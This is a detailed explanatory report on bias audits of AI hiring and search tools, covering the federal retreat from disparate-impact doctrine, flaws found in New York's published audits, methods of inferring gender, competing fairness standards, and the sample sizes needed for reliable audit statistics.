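A 2025 executive order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to stop using the disparate-impact doctrine in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a formal Justice Department opinion of 9 June, called the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional. It argues that nearly every hiring criterion affects some group more than another, so employers who fear liability for a disparity will choose people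 by race to correct their numbers, which is itself discrimination. The opinion would keep disparate impact only to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination, and would let an employer defend a practice by showing that it rationally serves a valid business purpose.

This objection has some force against a bare ratio but less against the three-step test, which lets an employer keep any criterion it can justify unless an equally effective and less harmful one is available. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the guidelines make justification too burdensome. To show that a test predicts performance at work, for example, an employer must document 34 "essential" items.

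The opinion did not repeal anything. It lacks the force of law, and employers can still face liability for disparate impact, according to *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring. *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, from SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, quotes a lawyer who makes the same point about private lawsuits. In September, the attorneys general of 14 states jointly declared the doctrine valid and enforceable, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026). But the EEOC put repeal of the guidelines on its agenda in July, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Until the repeal is final, the four-fifths rule remains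 in the guidelines, although federal agencies no longer pursue the kind of case it was written for.

Repealing the guidelines would not change how the impact ratio is calculated under Local Law 144, because the city's own rules define it. But those rules refer to the categories that employers must use in the EEO-1 report, which the EEOC voted 2–1 to end on 8 December 2026, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026). The city may have to write its own list of categories. Repealing the guidelines could also leave auditors with less data. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, points out that the guidelines require employers to keep enough demographic records to assess disparate impact. Without that requirement, fewer employers might ask applicants for their sex and race, and the city's audits already lack this information for many people.

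### What 116 published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of the law's results. The six researchers came from the ACLU and three universities. The ACLU campaigns for stronger regulation, so it has an interest in the findings, but the team released its data and code for others to check.

The city keeps no public register of audits, so the researchers had to look for them. For 18 months from July 2023, they periodically searched employers' careers pages, job descriptions and privacy policies, as well as auditors' websites and search engines. One audit on an auditor's site often led them to several more. Some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so the team saved permanent copies. One report disappeared before they had properly preserved it, so they dropped it from the study.

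The team found 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. Together the reports contained 116 audits, with the results for one tool and one type of job counted as one audit. Every report dealt at least partly with hiring. The team found audits for about 2 per cent of the 500 largest US companies, although many other employers may have decided that the law did not cover their tools. Employers with embarrassing ratios have a reason to decide this, so the sample may make hiring software look less biased than it is.

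Three-quarters of the reports used "historical data", meaning records of real applicants. Another 16 per cent used "test data", which the law allows when there are too few historical data for a statistically significant result. The researchers could not identify the data source for the other 9 per cent. Some of the test data were useless. One audit used scores from a random number generator, which would be about equal for men and women whatever the tool did. In another audit, every group in the test data had the same selection rate.

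The law lets an auditor pool historical data from several employers and several kinds of job, which creates its own problems. For example, two employers might use the same tool with different settings.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio of the less selected sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer X | 80 of 100 | 48 of 100 | 0.60 (women) |
| Employer Y | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 (men) |
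| Pooled | 120 of 200 | 108 of 200 | 0.90 (women) |

Both employers have a large disparity, but each could post the pooled ratio of 0.90. An employer can even rely on an audit that includes none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. Pooling different jobs can hide disparities in the same way. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study of tools that pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

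Pooling may also explain why some results appeared more than once. Four unrelated companies (JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington) posted reports on HireVue's tools that seemed to include results from the same analyses. Gerchick and colleagues call these repeats "silent duplicates" because nothing in the reports identifies them. In other cases, one report gave the same figures under two different cut-offs. All the duplicates came from one auditor, DCI Consulting Group, and all but one concerned HireVue. The researchers could not establish the cause of every repeat. A reader who counted each report as separate evidence about the tool would overestimate the amount of evidence.

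In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The researchers also treated the breakdowns by sex, race and combined group as separate sets of results, and 23 per cent of these sets included such a ratio. In 41 per cent of those sets, a group of non-White applicants fared less than four-fifths as well as a group of White applicants. The rest showed no clear pattern in which groups fared better.

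None of the low ratios came from a comparison by sex alone. This is modest evidence that the audited tools did not strongly favour men or women overall, but a comparison by sex also produces fewer ratios that could be low. Only one ratio can be below 1 with two sexes, compared with six for seven racial and ethnic categories and thirteen for fourteen combined groups, which often contain far fewer people. A ratio for a small group can easily drop below 0.8 by chance. An acceptable ratio for women as a whole can also hide a low one for Black women, as an earlier example showed.

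The results look worse when measured by the share of audits with at least one low ratio than by the share of all ratios that are low. An earlier study by Wright and colleagues, cited by Gerchick and colleagues, collected 386 ratios from 13 reports and found that 96 per cent were above 0.8. That figure and the 53 per cent of audits with a ratio below 0.8 can both be accurate, because an audit with twenty ratios needs only one below 0.8 to be counted.

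Audits differed even in the basic calculation. The law's definition uses the most selected group's rate as the denominator, so no ratio can exceed 1, but 54 per cent of audits contained one that did. Most of these came from DCI's audits of HireVue tools, where DCI's way of combining data sometimes made another group the reference. A different audit appeared to choose the reference only from groups that made up more than 2 per cent of the sample, then reported a ratio for a smaller group with a higher rate. In some tables, the selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied.

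In 86 per cent of audits, the researchers also could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it. They could not find the type of job in 62 per cent. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a successor in 2024, and some of those successors appeared to reuse data from the same period as the 2023 reports.

### People of unknown sex or race

Some applicants do not give their sex or race, and the auditor leaves them out of the calculation. In 83 per cent of the audits, some people were missing this information, and in several, those people far outnumbered the ones whose details the auditor had.

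To estimate how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds. Suppose that n people are known to belong to a group, that the tool selected s of them, and that x people are of unknown group. If all x belonged to this group and the tool rejected every one, the group would have n + x applicants and still only s selected. If the tool selected every one, s + x would be selected. The group's true selection rate therefore lies between these limits:

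s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

Dividing each limit by the reported rate of the most selected group gives bounds on the impact ratio. In the invented summary above, the tool selected 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, and the sex of 50 people was unknown. The women's selection rate therefore lies between 40/150 and 90/150, or 0.27 and 0.60. Dividing these limits by the men's rate of 0.50 gives an impact ratio between 0.53 and 1.2, so the published ratio of 0.80 is consistent with either a severe disadvantage or a moderate advantage for women.

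These bounds keep the men's rate at 0.50, so they assume that none of the 50 people whose group is unknown are men. Gerchick and colleagues offer the bounds as a demonstration and do not expect all these people to belong to one group. They also tried a milder assumption, that people whose group is unknown divide among the groups in the same proportions as the rest. In the example, 25 of the 50 would then be women. The true extremes are slightly wider than the results under either assumption, because some of the 50 could be men, whose results would also change the men's rate.

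| Assumption about the 50 people | Lowest impact ratio for women | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| All are women | 0.53 | 1.20 |
| Half are women, and the men's rate stays at 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.04 |
| Any mixture, with the men's rate recalculated | 0.52 | 1.30 |

The lowest figure in the last row occurs if 38 of the people are women the tool rejected and 12 are men it selected.

Across the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8 under the extreme assumption and 28 per cent under the milder one. For the smallest groups, the ratio could take almost any value. If an audit includes four Native Hawaiian applicants, two of them selected, and 50 people of unknown race, the group's selection rate could be anything from 4 to 96 per cent.

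The 70 per cent figure measures how often the published numbers are inconclusive, not how many tools discriminate. The lower bounds cannot all be true at once, because the same 50 people cannot all be Asian and all be Black. The true figure could also be lower than the milder one. Gerchick and colleagues reviewed research on how employers collect demographic data and concluded that people who withhold their details are unlikely to resemble those who give them.

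They recommend that auditors publish the selection rate of people whose sex or race is unknown, which might tighten the bounds. In the example, this would barely help. If the tool selected 20 of the 50 people of unknown sex, the women's impact ratio could still be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.30, because those 20 could all be men or all be women. To narrow the range much, auditors would need to know the sex of more people.

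### Scoring against the median

An audit with complete data can still mislead if the tool gives scores. The auditor must compare the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer with many applicants may interview only those near the top. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the audit shows no disparity. The employer then interviews the 20 highest scorers, who are 15 men and 5 women.

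| Cut-off | Men above it | Women above it | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Top 20 | 15 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 0.33 |

The published ratio is 1, but a man is three times as likely as a woman to get an interview.

Less contrived numbers give a similar result. Suppose men's and women's scores follow bell curves of the same width, and the average man scores a fifth of a standard deviation higher. The ratio for women is 0.85 at the median, 0.70 if the employer takes the top tenth and 0.59 if it takes the top hundredth. The tool satisfies the four-fifths rule in the audit, which uses the median, but violates it when the employer takes only the top tenth or fewer. An audit can also overstate the disparity. If 60 men and 40 women scored above the median but the 20 top scorers, who got the interviews, were evenly split, the audit would report a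 ratio of 0.67 even though equal numbers of men and women were interviewed.

A vendor whose customers use different cut-offs needs a common point of comparison, and the median provides one. Gerchick and colleagues would also have auditors measure disparities at all points in the distribution of scores and explain how employers use the tool. An employer that knows its own cut-off could report the ratio there. But far fewer applicants are in the top 20 than in the top half, so that ratio will fluctuate more.

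### Proposed repairs and the auditors' side

Several of the ten recommendations by Gerchick and colleagues would make audits easier to find and compare. Employers would submit their audits to the enforcing agency, which would keep them all on one public page. Employers would also post each audit at a standard web address and leave old ones online. The audits would be machine-readable and include the tool's version number, the date of first use and the period the data cover. These changes would cost little and would have spared the researchers much of their searching.

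Other recommendations concern the measurements. Besides adding the bounds for missing data and the extra cut-offs, auditors would explain how they pooled and filtered records. Where feasible, they would get more access to the tool, such as the "de facto" white-box access that Casper and colleagues describe. They would also examine discrimination by more characteristics, such as disability, pregnancy and age. This would address a gap in the law, but it would leave more data missing, because many applicants would hesitate to tell an employer that they are pregnant or disabled.

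The remaining proposals would attach consequences to audits. Reports would name the people responsible for acting on the results and describe how the company makes such decisions. Employers would have to register a compliant audit before using a tool, and would face clear penalties if they didn't. Auditors could state an overall conclusion, but only under published guidelines.

Gerchick and colleagues want such guidelines because auditors and vendors already draw conclusions of their own. One audit based entirely on test data used a dashboard to rate results green, yellow or red, and every result was green. A vendor wrote that its audit had made sure its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. BABL AI, which produced 16 per cent of the reports, declared that a matching tool sold by Eightfold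 had "passed", although demographic data were missing for the vast majority of the people the tool had assessed. The researchers found no published audit in which BABL AI had failed a tool on any point.

The assurance framework that BABL AI's staff published suggests a defence of the word "passed". In an audit against written criteria, it means that the auditee met those criteria, some of which can concern its procedures and be met whatever its impact ratios are. Auditors can reasonably use the word this way, but a job applicant is likely to think it means the tool is fair. Some auditors also see shortcomings in the law. The framework proposes more demanding audits than the city requires, and in interviews by Groves and colleagues, other auditors complained that they could not get the data they needed and worried that the law's loose wording would let less scrupulous firms choose favourable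 figures. DCI's reports describe the method of combining data that produced ratios above 1, so a careful reader can at least see how it departs from the law's definition.

None of the ten recommendations would make 0.8 a pass mark. A fixed threshold would give the audits more force, but it would also give employers a reason to pool data or choose cut-offs that bring the ratio up to the threshold, and it would invite the federal government's objection that employers will select people by race or sex to meet it. Gerchick and colleagues instead want regulators to require better evidence first. They concede that even all ten changes would probably not be enough, partly because an audit of one tool leaves out the other software and the recruiters involved in hiring decisions.

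## How audits define gender and gender fairness

New York's bias audits compare men and women using the sex that applicants reported to the employer. Auditors without such records have to work out people's gender some other way. To audit gender fairness, auditors must decide how to assign each person a gender and, separately, what counts as fair between the genders.

### Four ways to assign a gender

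Auditors can ask people their gender, consult official records, infer it from first names or judge it from appearance. Each method measures something slightly different.

| Method | What it measures | Main problem | For whom it works worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | How people describe themselves | Missing answers | People who would rather not say |
| Official records | What an institution has on file | Few categories, old entries | Non-binary people and people who have transitioned |
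| First names | Which gender usually has the name | Shared and unfamiliar names | Non-binary people, women with Chinese names |
| Appearance | How a person looks to an observer or a program | Reliance on conventional looks | Transgender and non-binary people |

Self-report is the best evidence of how people identify, but the auditor has to reach them and they have to answer. Official records such as personnel files may cover more people, but *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* points out that researchers can't openly redistribute these records, which makes the work hard for others to check.

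Outside auditors often infer gender from first names. A typical program looks up each name in a reference list, such as US baby names, and picks the more common gender. If 77 per cent of the people called Leslie on the list are women, the program labels every Leslie a woman and gets about 23 per cent of them wrong. The list may also describe the wrong population. Andrea, for example, is usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's name in Italy.

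*Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) compared gender labels inferred from names with the self-reported gender of 19,924 authors of social science articles. Genderize.io, the most popular of the four programs tested, was wrong about 4.6 per cent of them. It was wrong 3.5 times as often about women as about men, and its error rate was 43 per cent for Chinese women and 13 per cent for Chinese men. It misclassified all 139 non-binary scholars, because it has no such category, and 57 per cent of transgender scholars, most of whom were also non-binary. The published figures imply an error rate of roughly one in ten for the transgender men and women, who numbered fewer than 50.

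*Inferring Mobility of Care Travel Behavior From Transit Origin-Destination Data* (2022) found a similar pattern among bus riders in Washington, DC. First names gave the right gender for 94 per cent of survey respondents, but the error rate was 3 per cent for white men and almost 15 per cent for Asian women.

Inferring gender from appearance also has limits. *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) tested commercial services that classify people in photographs. The services were wrong about transgender people more than a third of the time and could not classify anyone as non-binary, according to CU Boulder's summary of its researchers' work, *Facial recognition software has a gender problem* (2019). Even so, faces can be a better guide than names for some nationalities. In *Inferring Gender from Names on the Web* (2016), a list of US names scored 0.94 out of 1 for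 people from Britain but 0.20 for people from China, while the face classifier Face++ scored 0.81 for people from Britain and 0.65 for people from China.

Whether an audit should use self-reported gender depends on what it tests. A recruiter who skims a résumé responds to the gender the name suggests, whatever the applicant's identity, so a résumé test can reasonably vary the name. Lockhart and colleagues accept name-based labels when the research is about perceived gender. But an auditor who wants to know how women fared under a system has to know which people are women.

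### How wrong labels change the result

Suppose a hiring tool advances 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.70. The auditor infers gender from names and mislabels a fifth of each group, with errors unrelated to whom the tool advanced.

| | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Women | 100 | 35 | 0.35 |
| Labelled men (80 men, 20 women) | 100 | 47 | 0.47 |
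| Labelled women (80 women, 20 men) | 100 | 38 | 0.38 |

The auditor calculates a ratio of 0.38 ÷ 0.47, or 0.81, so a tool that violates the four-fifths rule appears to satisfy it. Random errors like these mix the groups and shrink the measured gap between them. Errors related to the outcome can widen or shrink the gap. For example, if the tool tended to reject the same women whose names the program misread, the remaining women would have a higher selection rate than women as a whole.

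A program that infers gender from names can be accurate overall and still miss many women. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) compared one widely used program, genderComputer, with human judgements of the same names. The program was 84 per cent accurate but recognised only 59 per cent of the women. A later correction raised the second figure to 83 per cent. The human judges were also guessing from names, so the comparison may miss mistakes that people and the program share.

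### Attempts to improve the labels

Many researchers keep only the labels that the program gives with high confidence. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* found that this reduces mistakes among the people who are still labelled but leaves many more unlabelled, especially people from Asian countries. The Washington researchers rejected a strict cut-off because it would have removed a disproportionate number of women and riders of colour.

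Language models have the same weakness in a less obvious form. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) tested several programs on 10,000 Chinese given names in Latin spelling, chosen to include many ambiguous ones. Genderize.io labelled 79 per cent of the names and picked the more common gender for 70 per cent of those. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, labelled only 8 per cent of the names and picked the more common gender for 85 per cent of those. The two were equally accurate on the names they both labelled, so Haiku's apparent advantage came from declining the difficult names. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more accurate than Genderize.io even on shared names, but it labelled only 28 per cent of the full set. Even a program that always chose the more common gender would be right for only about 80 per cent of people, because many of these names belong to both men and women.

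*Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) combined survey answers, names and the judgement of people who looked at photographs to label the gender of computer science faculty. When the researchers checked the combined method against 811 people's own answers, it was correct for about 98 per cent of them, but its 17 mistakes included all 15 non-binary scholars. The people looking at photographs had recognised three of the 15 as non-binary, but the method relied on names first and had already labelled those three as men or women.

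Another approach leaves errors in individual labels and corrects the group estimate. Lockhart and colleagues recommend using the program's probabilities, so that a person named Leslie counts as 0.77 of a woman. Pipal and colleagues tested this on race, using North Carolina voters who had reported their race. Treating each program's labels as fact understated the gap between White and Black voters in Democratic registration by 36 to 65 per cent, and weighting by probabilities understated it by 58 to 81 per cent. BIRDiE, a method that estimates race and the outcome together, came within 0.03 of the true gap of 0.53. It relies on the assumption that a name doesn't help predict the outcome once race and location are known. Nobody has validated an equivalent method for gender.

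For now, the most dependable remedy is to ask a sample of the people in the audit for their gender and publish the error rate for each group, as the Washington study did. Lockhart and colleagues also suggest inferring gender from names only for groups in which this works well, or not inferring it at all when that isn't justified. Limiting the audit to those groups makes the figures more reliable, but it leaves out the people whose gender the program is worst at inferring.

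### People outside the two categories

*WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2025) reviewed 176 academic audits of online platforms. Of the 38 that examined gender, 32 treated it as binary. Two others used "non-binary" as an umbrella term, and a few included identities such as transgender or genderqueer. Twelve of the 38 examined gender without any other characteristic, so they could not find problems specific to groups such as older women. The review covers systems that the public can use directly, so it does not show how common binary categories are in audits of software used by employers or courts.

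Auditors have practical reasons to use only two gender categories. Non-binary people made up 0.7 per cent of Lockhart and colleagues' sample. At that rate, an employer with 500 applicants would have three or four non-binary applicants, and a single decision would change the group's selection rate by at least 25 percentage points. Publishing that rate could also reveal what happened to an identifiable person. The law may not require more than two categories either. New York's hiring law takes its sex categories from a federal form and lets auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data.

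*Nonbinary Systems* (2020), on gender equity in planetary science, objects that non-binary people have "no acceptable outcome" under such methods, since researchers either misclassify or discard them. Small numbers are a good reason not to publish a ratio for non-binary applicants, but they do not justify counting those applicants as men or women. An auditor can at least report how many people the two categories leave out. A matched-pair test can also include a version of each résumé with the pronoun "they", which requires no data about real people.

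### An audit of images of transgender people

Collecting data about a small group can itself harm its members. *Feeling fixes* (Keyes and Austin, 2022) investigates the HRT Transgender Dataset, which contains over a million images of 38 people. Researchers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington took the images from YouTube videos in which transgender people recorded the effects of hormone replacement therapy, often to help others considering it. The researchers wanted face recognition software to keep identifying people as hormones changed their faces. Their leader publicly suggested that terrorists could use the treatment to cross the US border undetected.

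Keyes and Austin, who are both trans, filed a public records request and received about 90 emails. The university had no notes on the project and no record of an ethics review, and it had only fragments of email from before 2014. The research team had said that the videos had licences permitting reuse, that it shared only links to them, and that it stopped doing so in 2014. Keyes and Austin found no video with such a licence, and they found that the team had continued to give others access after 2014. In April 2021, anyone with the right web address could still download the full video files. The team had approved all 16 recorded requests for the data, from 15 institutions in seven countries, and several recipients appeared to have passed the data on.

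The auditors decided to notify the people in the videos, so they first had to identify them. Starting from links that were almost ten years old, they reconstructed 29 videos and found names, email addresses or other social media accounts in 17 cases. They notified seven people, and none replied. Those people may have been distressed or indifferent, or may have abandoned their email accounts. By tracing them, the auditors repeated part of the intrusion they were investigating. They argue that they had a duty to give these people the information the original team had denied them, because they knew what had happened and were able to help.

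The work also affected the auditors. Both kept journals, and one described feeling inferior to the women in the videos. Their anger made them read the records more closely, but they doubt that employees doing an internal audit could express such anger and then keep working with the colleagues responsible. A company that recruits people from marginalised groups to examine its systems may therefore harm those employees while protecting its users.

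This is the experience of two people with one dataset, so it cannot show how often audits have such effects. But their practical point applies widely, since datasets pass between institutions and countries, and an auditor can trace them only if everyone who handles them keeps records and has a duty to answer questions. Keyes and Austin want audit rules to create such duties and organisations to support the people who do the work. They also want audits to change how developers think, so that developers don't build harmful systems in the first place.

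### Bias-preserving and bias-transforming fairness

Even with perfect gender labels, an auditor has to choose a standard of fairness. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) classifies fairness measures by whether a system that reproduced its target data without error would always satisfy them. If it would, the measure is "bias-preserving", because a system can satisfy it while reproducing whatever inequality the data contain. If the system could fail, the measure is "bias-transforming".

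The hiring tool in the first section advanced all the qualified applicants and no others. It had equal error rates for men and women but an impact ratio of 0.8. Equal error rates are therefore a bias-preserving standard, while equal selection rates are a bias-transforming one. Wachter and colleagues found that 13 of the 20 measures in a 2018 review were bias-preserving.

The distinction matters most when the target data record past human decisions. Suppose a firm's managers favoured men, and a hiring tool learns to predict whom they would have hired. If it copied them perfectly, it would have equal error rates for men and women but would still favour men. Wachter and colleagues argue that European Union law aims at "substantive" equality (reducing the disadvantages that groups start with) as well as "formal" equality (treating like cases alike). They conclude that organisations using bias-preserving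 measures to make decisions may have to justify the resulting disparities, and recommend bias-transforming measures instead.

They also acknowledge that bias-transforming measures can do harm. If a bank approved loans at equal rates for two groups with unequal incomes, more people in the poorer group might go bankrupt after receiving loans they could not repay. They say the choice of measure matters less in an investigation than in a decision, because an investigator can calculate several measures without acting on any of them.

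### German professors in search results

Urchs, Thurner and colleagues (2025), in *Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?*, applied what they call a bias-preserving standard to German professors. Under this standard, a search system is fair if it accurately reflects real-world gender distributions without introducing, amplifying or reinforcing bias. They argue that a bias-transforming test needs an ideal world as its benchmark, but societies disagree about what that world would look like and no dataset could describe it, whereas the existing world can be measured. They acknowledge that people could misuse their approach to justify existing inequality, or take a good result as proof that an algorithm is neutral.

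The full sample had 1,182 female and 200 male professors of computer science and of social work or social pedagogy. It included all the women in the relevant departments at universities of applied sciences, which are more practical and often less prestigious than traditional universities, and random samples of 50 for every other group. The paper describes gender as social, fluid and non-binary, but the data have only two categories. A student assigned each professor's gender from the name and picture on the university's website. The student was told to write "unknown" when in doubt and never did, which shows that the student felt certain, but nobody checked the labels with the professors.

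The researchers searched Google for each professor's name and institution and sorted the first 100 results by type. Men had more links overall and a higher median, and more women than men had very few links. Yet women's university profiles were slightly more complete: 70.2 per cent of women and 66.2 per cent of men had a publication list, and 68.9 per cent of women and 62.5 per cent of men had a CV. The paper contradicts itself on whose research profiles and social media ranked higher, with men ahead in the findings and women ahead in the discussion.

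For the publication databases, the researchers used a smaller sample of 40 women and 40 men. They took keywords from these professors' profiles, entered each into the ACM Digital Library, Springer Link and Beltz, and collected up to 1,000 results per search. Only 44 of the 48,541 publications they retrieved matched anyone in the sample, too few for a useful comparison between women and men.

Urchs and colleagues report no overt discrimination but conclude that the systems amplify disparities and so fail the study's standard. The Google results are weak evidence for this because the women and men had different kinds of jobs. About 73 per cent of the women taught social work at universities of applied sciences, compared with 25 per cent of the men. Half the men worked at traditional universities, compared with 8 per cent of the women. The published comparison groups everyone by gender, so differences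 in field or prestige could explain the gap in links.

Their standard also requires a measure of professors' prominence that does not come from the search engine. In the smaller sample, men generally listed more publications. If that was also true of the full sample, Google may have reflected an existing difference instead of amplifying it. For the databases, the researchers treated the smaller sample's gender make-up as the real-world distribution, although the sample was half women only because they had designed it that way.

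### The choice of reference population

In a hypothetical example, a field has 100 professors, 20 of them women, and a search for experts returns 10 professors, 2 of them women. The search returns 10% of the women and 10% of the men, so the impact ratio among professors is 1. An audit that uses a different reference population can reach a different verdict on the same ten results.

| Reference population | Women expected in ten places | Verdict on two women |
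|---|---|---|
| The ten most-cited professors, including one woman | 1 | More than expected |
| All professors, 20 per cent of them women | 2 | Passes |
| Recent doctoral graduates, 40 per cent of them women | 4 | Fails |
| Women and men equally | 5 | Fails |

The example also shows that the two papers use "bias-preserving" differently. Urchs and colleagues would apply the term to a comparison with all professors, because it takes the existing profession as given. But that comparison requires equal selection rates, which Wachter and colleagues classify as bias-transforming. A search that ranked people perfectly by citations would show only one woman and so fail the comparison. The comparison corrects for unequal citations among professors but not for inequality in who became a professor.

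The choice of reference should depend on the purpose of the search. All professors are a sensible reference for a directory of current experts, while a page meant to show students what kinds of people could work in the field might reasonably aim for equal numbers of women and men. The auditor also needs more than one search, because a program that picked ten of these professors at random would show no women about 10 per cent of the time.

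Wachter and colleagues want organisations to publish the conditions behind a fairness measure along with the results, so that regulators and the people affected can dispute them. Here, the auditor could report that women received 20 per cent of the places, and that they made up 20 per cent of professors but 40 per cent of recent doctoral graduates. A reader who thinks the profession itself excludes women could then reject the pass without repeating the audit.

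## How much access and data an auditor needs

An auditor with accurate gender labels and a defensible standard can still reach the wrong conclusion if the data cover too few people to distinguish a real disparity from chance, or if the evidence is inside a system that the auditor can only query.

### Gaps that chance can produce

In the first section's example, a hiring tool advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. If the auditor only wants to know what happened to these 200 people, the gap is exactly 10 percentage points. But auditors usually want to know how a tool treats men and women in general, including next year's applicants, and another 200 applicants would have produced a somewhat different gap. The standard error measures this variation. For selection rates a and b in two groups of n people each, it is

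√{[a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)]/n}

The standard error here is √[(0.25 + 0.24)/100], or 0.07, so the 10-point gap is about 1.4 standard errors. A tool that treated men and women alike would produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, about 15 per cent of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if chance would produce it less than 5 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true gaps that fit the data, runs from a 4-point advantage for women to a 24-point advantage for men.

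The four-fifths rule does not account for sample size. Suppose a tool advances half of men and half of women in the long run. The impact ratio would still fall below the rule's 0.8 threshold in about one audit in nine with 100 men and 100 women, and in 46 per cent of audits with 20 of each.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for planning an audit large enough to avoid this problem. If s is the first group's share of the sample, the total number of people needed is

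N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a)/s + b(1 − b)/(1 − s)]/(a − b)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level, and the 0.84 from 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap if it is real. For rates of 0.5 and 0.4 in groups of equal size, N is 7.85 × 0.98/0.01, or about 770 people (385 per group). With only 100 per group, the power is about 30 per cent, so the audit would miss a real 10-point gap about seven times in ten. Detecting a smaller gap, between 50 and 45 per cent, takes 1,562 people per group.

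The number of people an audit needs also depends on what it measures. In the example, the tool rejected 5 of 50 qualified men and 15 of 50 qualified women. That 20-point gap in false negative rates is about 2.6 standard errors, so the same audit finds a significant gap in false negatives but not in selection rates. When the gaps are of similar size, though, error rates usually take more data, because each one is calculated from only some members of each group. Singh and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether Americans earn above $50,000. Detecting its 9-point gap in positive predictions between Black and white people would take 855 people. Detecting its 11-point gap in false negative rates would take 1,379, and detecting its 3-point gap in false positive rates would take 6,540.

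A statistically insignificant result does not show that a tool is fair. The usual test is less likely to find bias when a company has few records. Singh and colleagues suggest that internal auditors might reverse the test, so that a model counts as fair only if the data rule out a gap above some tolerance. This would suit outside auditors too, but it requires a lot of data. Even if a tool selected exactly half of each sex, an auditor would need about 1,570 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of showing that men's advantage was below 5 percentage points. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) also builds fairness measures from hypothesis tests, and reports experiments in which these measures encouraged collecting more data.

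### Small groups and many comparisons

Most applicant pools do not split into groups of equal size. The table applies the formula to a tool that selects one group at a rate of 0.4 and everyone else at 0.5.

| Group's share of applicants | Applicants needed | Members of the group among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 770 | 385 |
| 10 per cent | 2,102 | 210 |
| 2 per cent | 9,619 | 192 |

An auditor who can choose whom to include can use a smaller sample by taking a larger share of it from the smaller group. Black people made up 7 per cent of the income data, and the figure of 855 assumes that the auditor samples Black and white people in nearly equal numbers. A simple random sample would need more than 3,000 people. An auditor working from an employer's records cannot add people from the smaller group, because the number of applicants is fixed.

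New York's 2 per cent threshold for publishing a group's impact ratio is a poor guide to reliability. The auditor may leave out a group that makes up 1.5 per cent of 100,000 applicants, even though its 1,500 members are enough for a reliable ratio. In a pool of 500, a group with a 3 per cent share has only 15 members, but the auditor must publish its ratio. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) warns that dropping small groups can further marginalise people who are already marginalised. That risk is greatest for groups defined by several characteristics, such as older Black women, because each added characteristic makes the group smaller.

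The standard error is misleading for very small groups. If a tool selects none of a group's four applicants, the estimated standard error is zero, as though the auditor knew the group's selection rate exactly. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) proposes a Bayesian test for such cases. A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of plausible rates and updates it with the data. If the auditor starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, after four rejections there is a 95 per cent probability that the true rate is between 0.5 and 52 per cent. This range is too wide to support a verdict, but unlike the standard error of zero, it reflects the uncertainty in a sample of four.

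Testing many groups can also produce false alarms. An auditor who makes 13 independent comparisons at the 5 per cent level has a 49 per cent chance of at least one, even if the tool is fair to everyone. Looking only at the worst result has a similar effect. If a tool gives 14 groups of 100 people the same 50 per cent chance of selection, the highest and lowest observed rates will differ by about 17 percentage points on average, so the lowest impact ratio will typically be near 0.71. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* finds that common summaries of disparity across groups exaggerate it for this reason, especially when some groups are small. Chance could therefore explain part of Gerchick and colleagues' finding that 53 per cent of New York's audits contained a ratio below 0.8.

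The simplest remedy is to divide the 5 per cent significance level among the comparisons. With 13 comparisons, each test must use a level of about 0.4 per cent, which raises the number of people needed per group from 385 to about 680. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* describes another method, by Cherian and Candès, which resamples the data many times to calculate error bounds that cover many groups at once.

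Auditors should allow for chance without ignoring small gaps. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites surveys finding that auditors who neglect estimation error both raise false alarms and overlook small but real disparities in large groups. With 100,000 women, a gap of one percentage point would mean about 1,000 fewer of them get an interview, even though the impact ratio might be 0.98.

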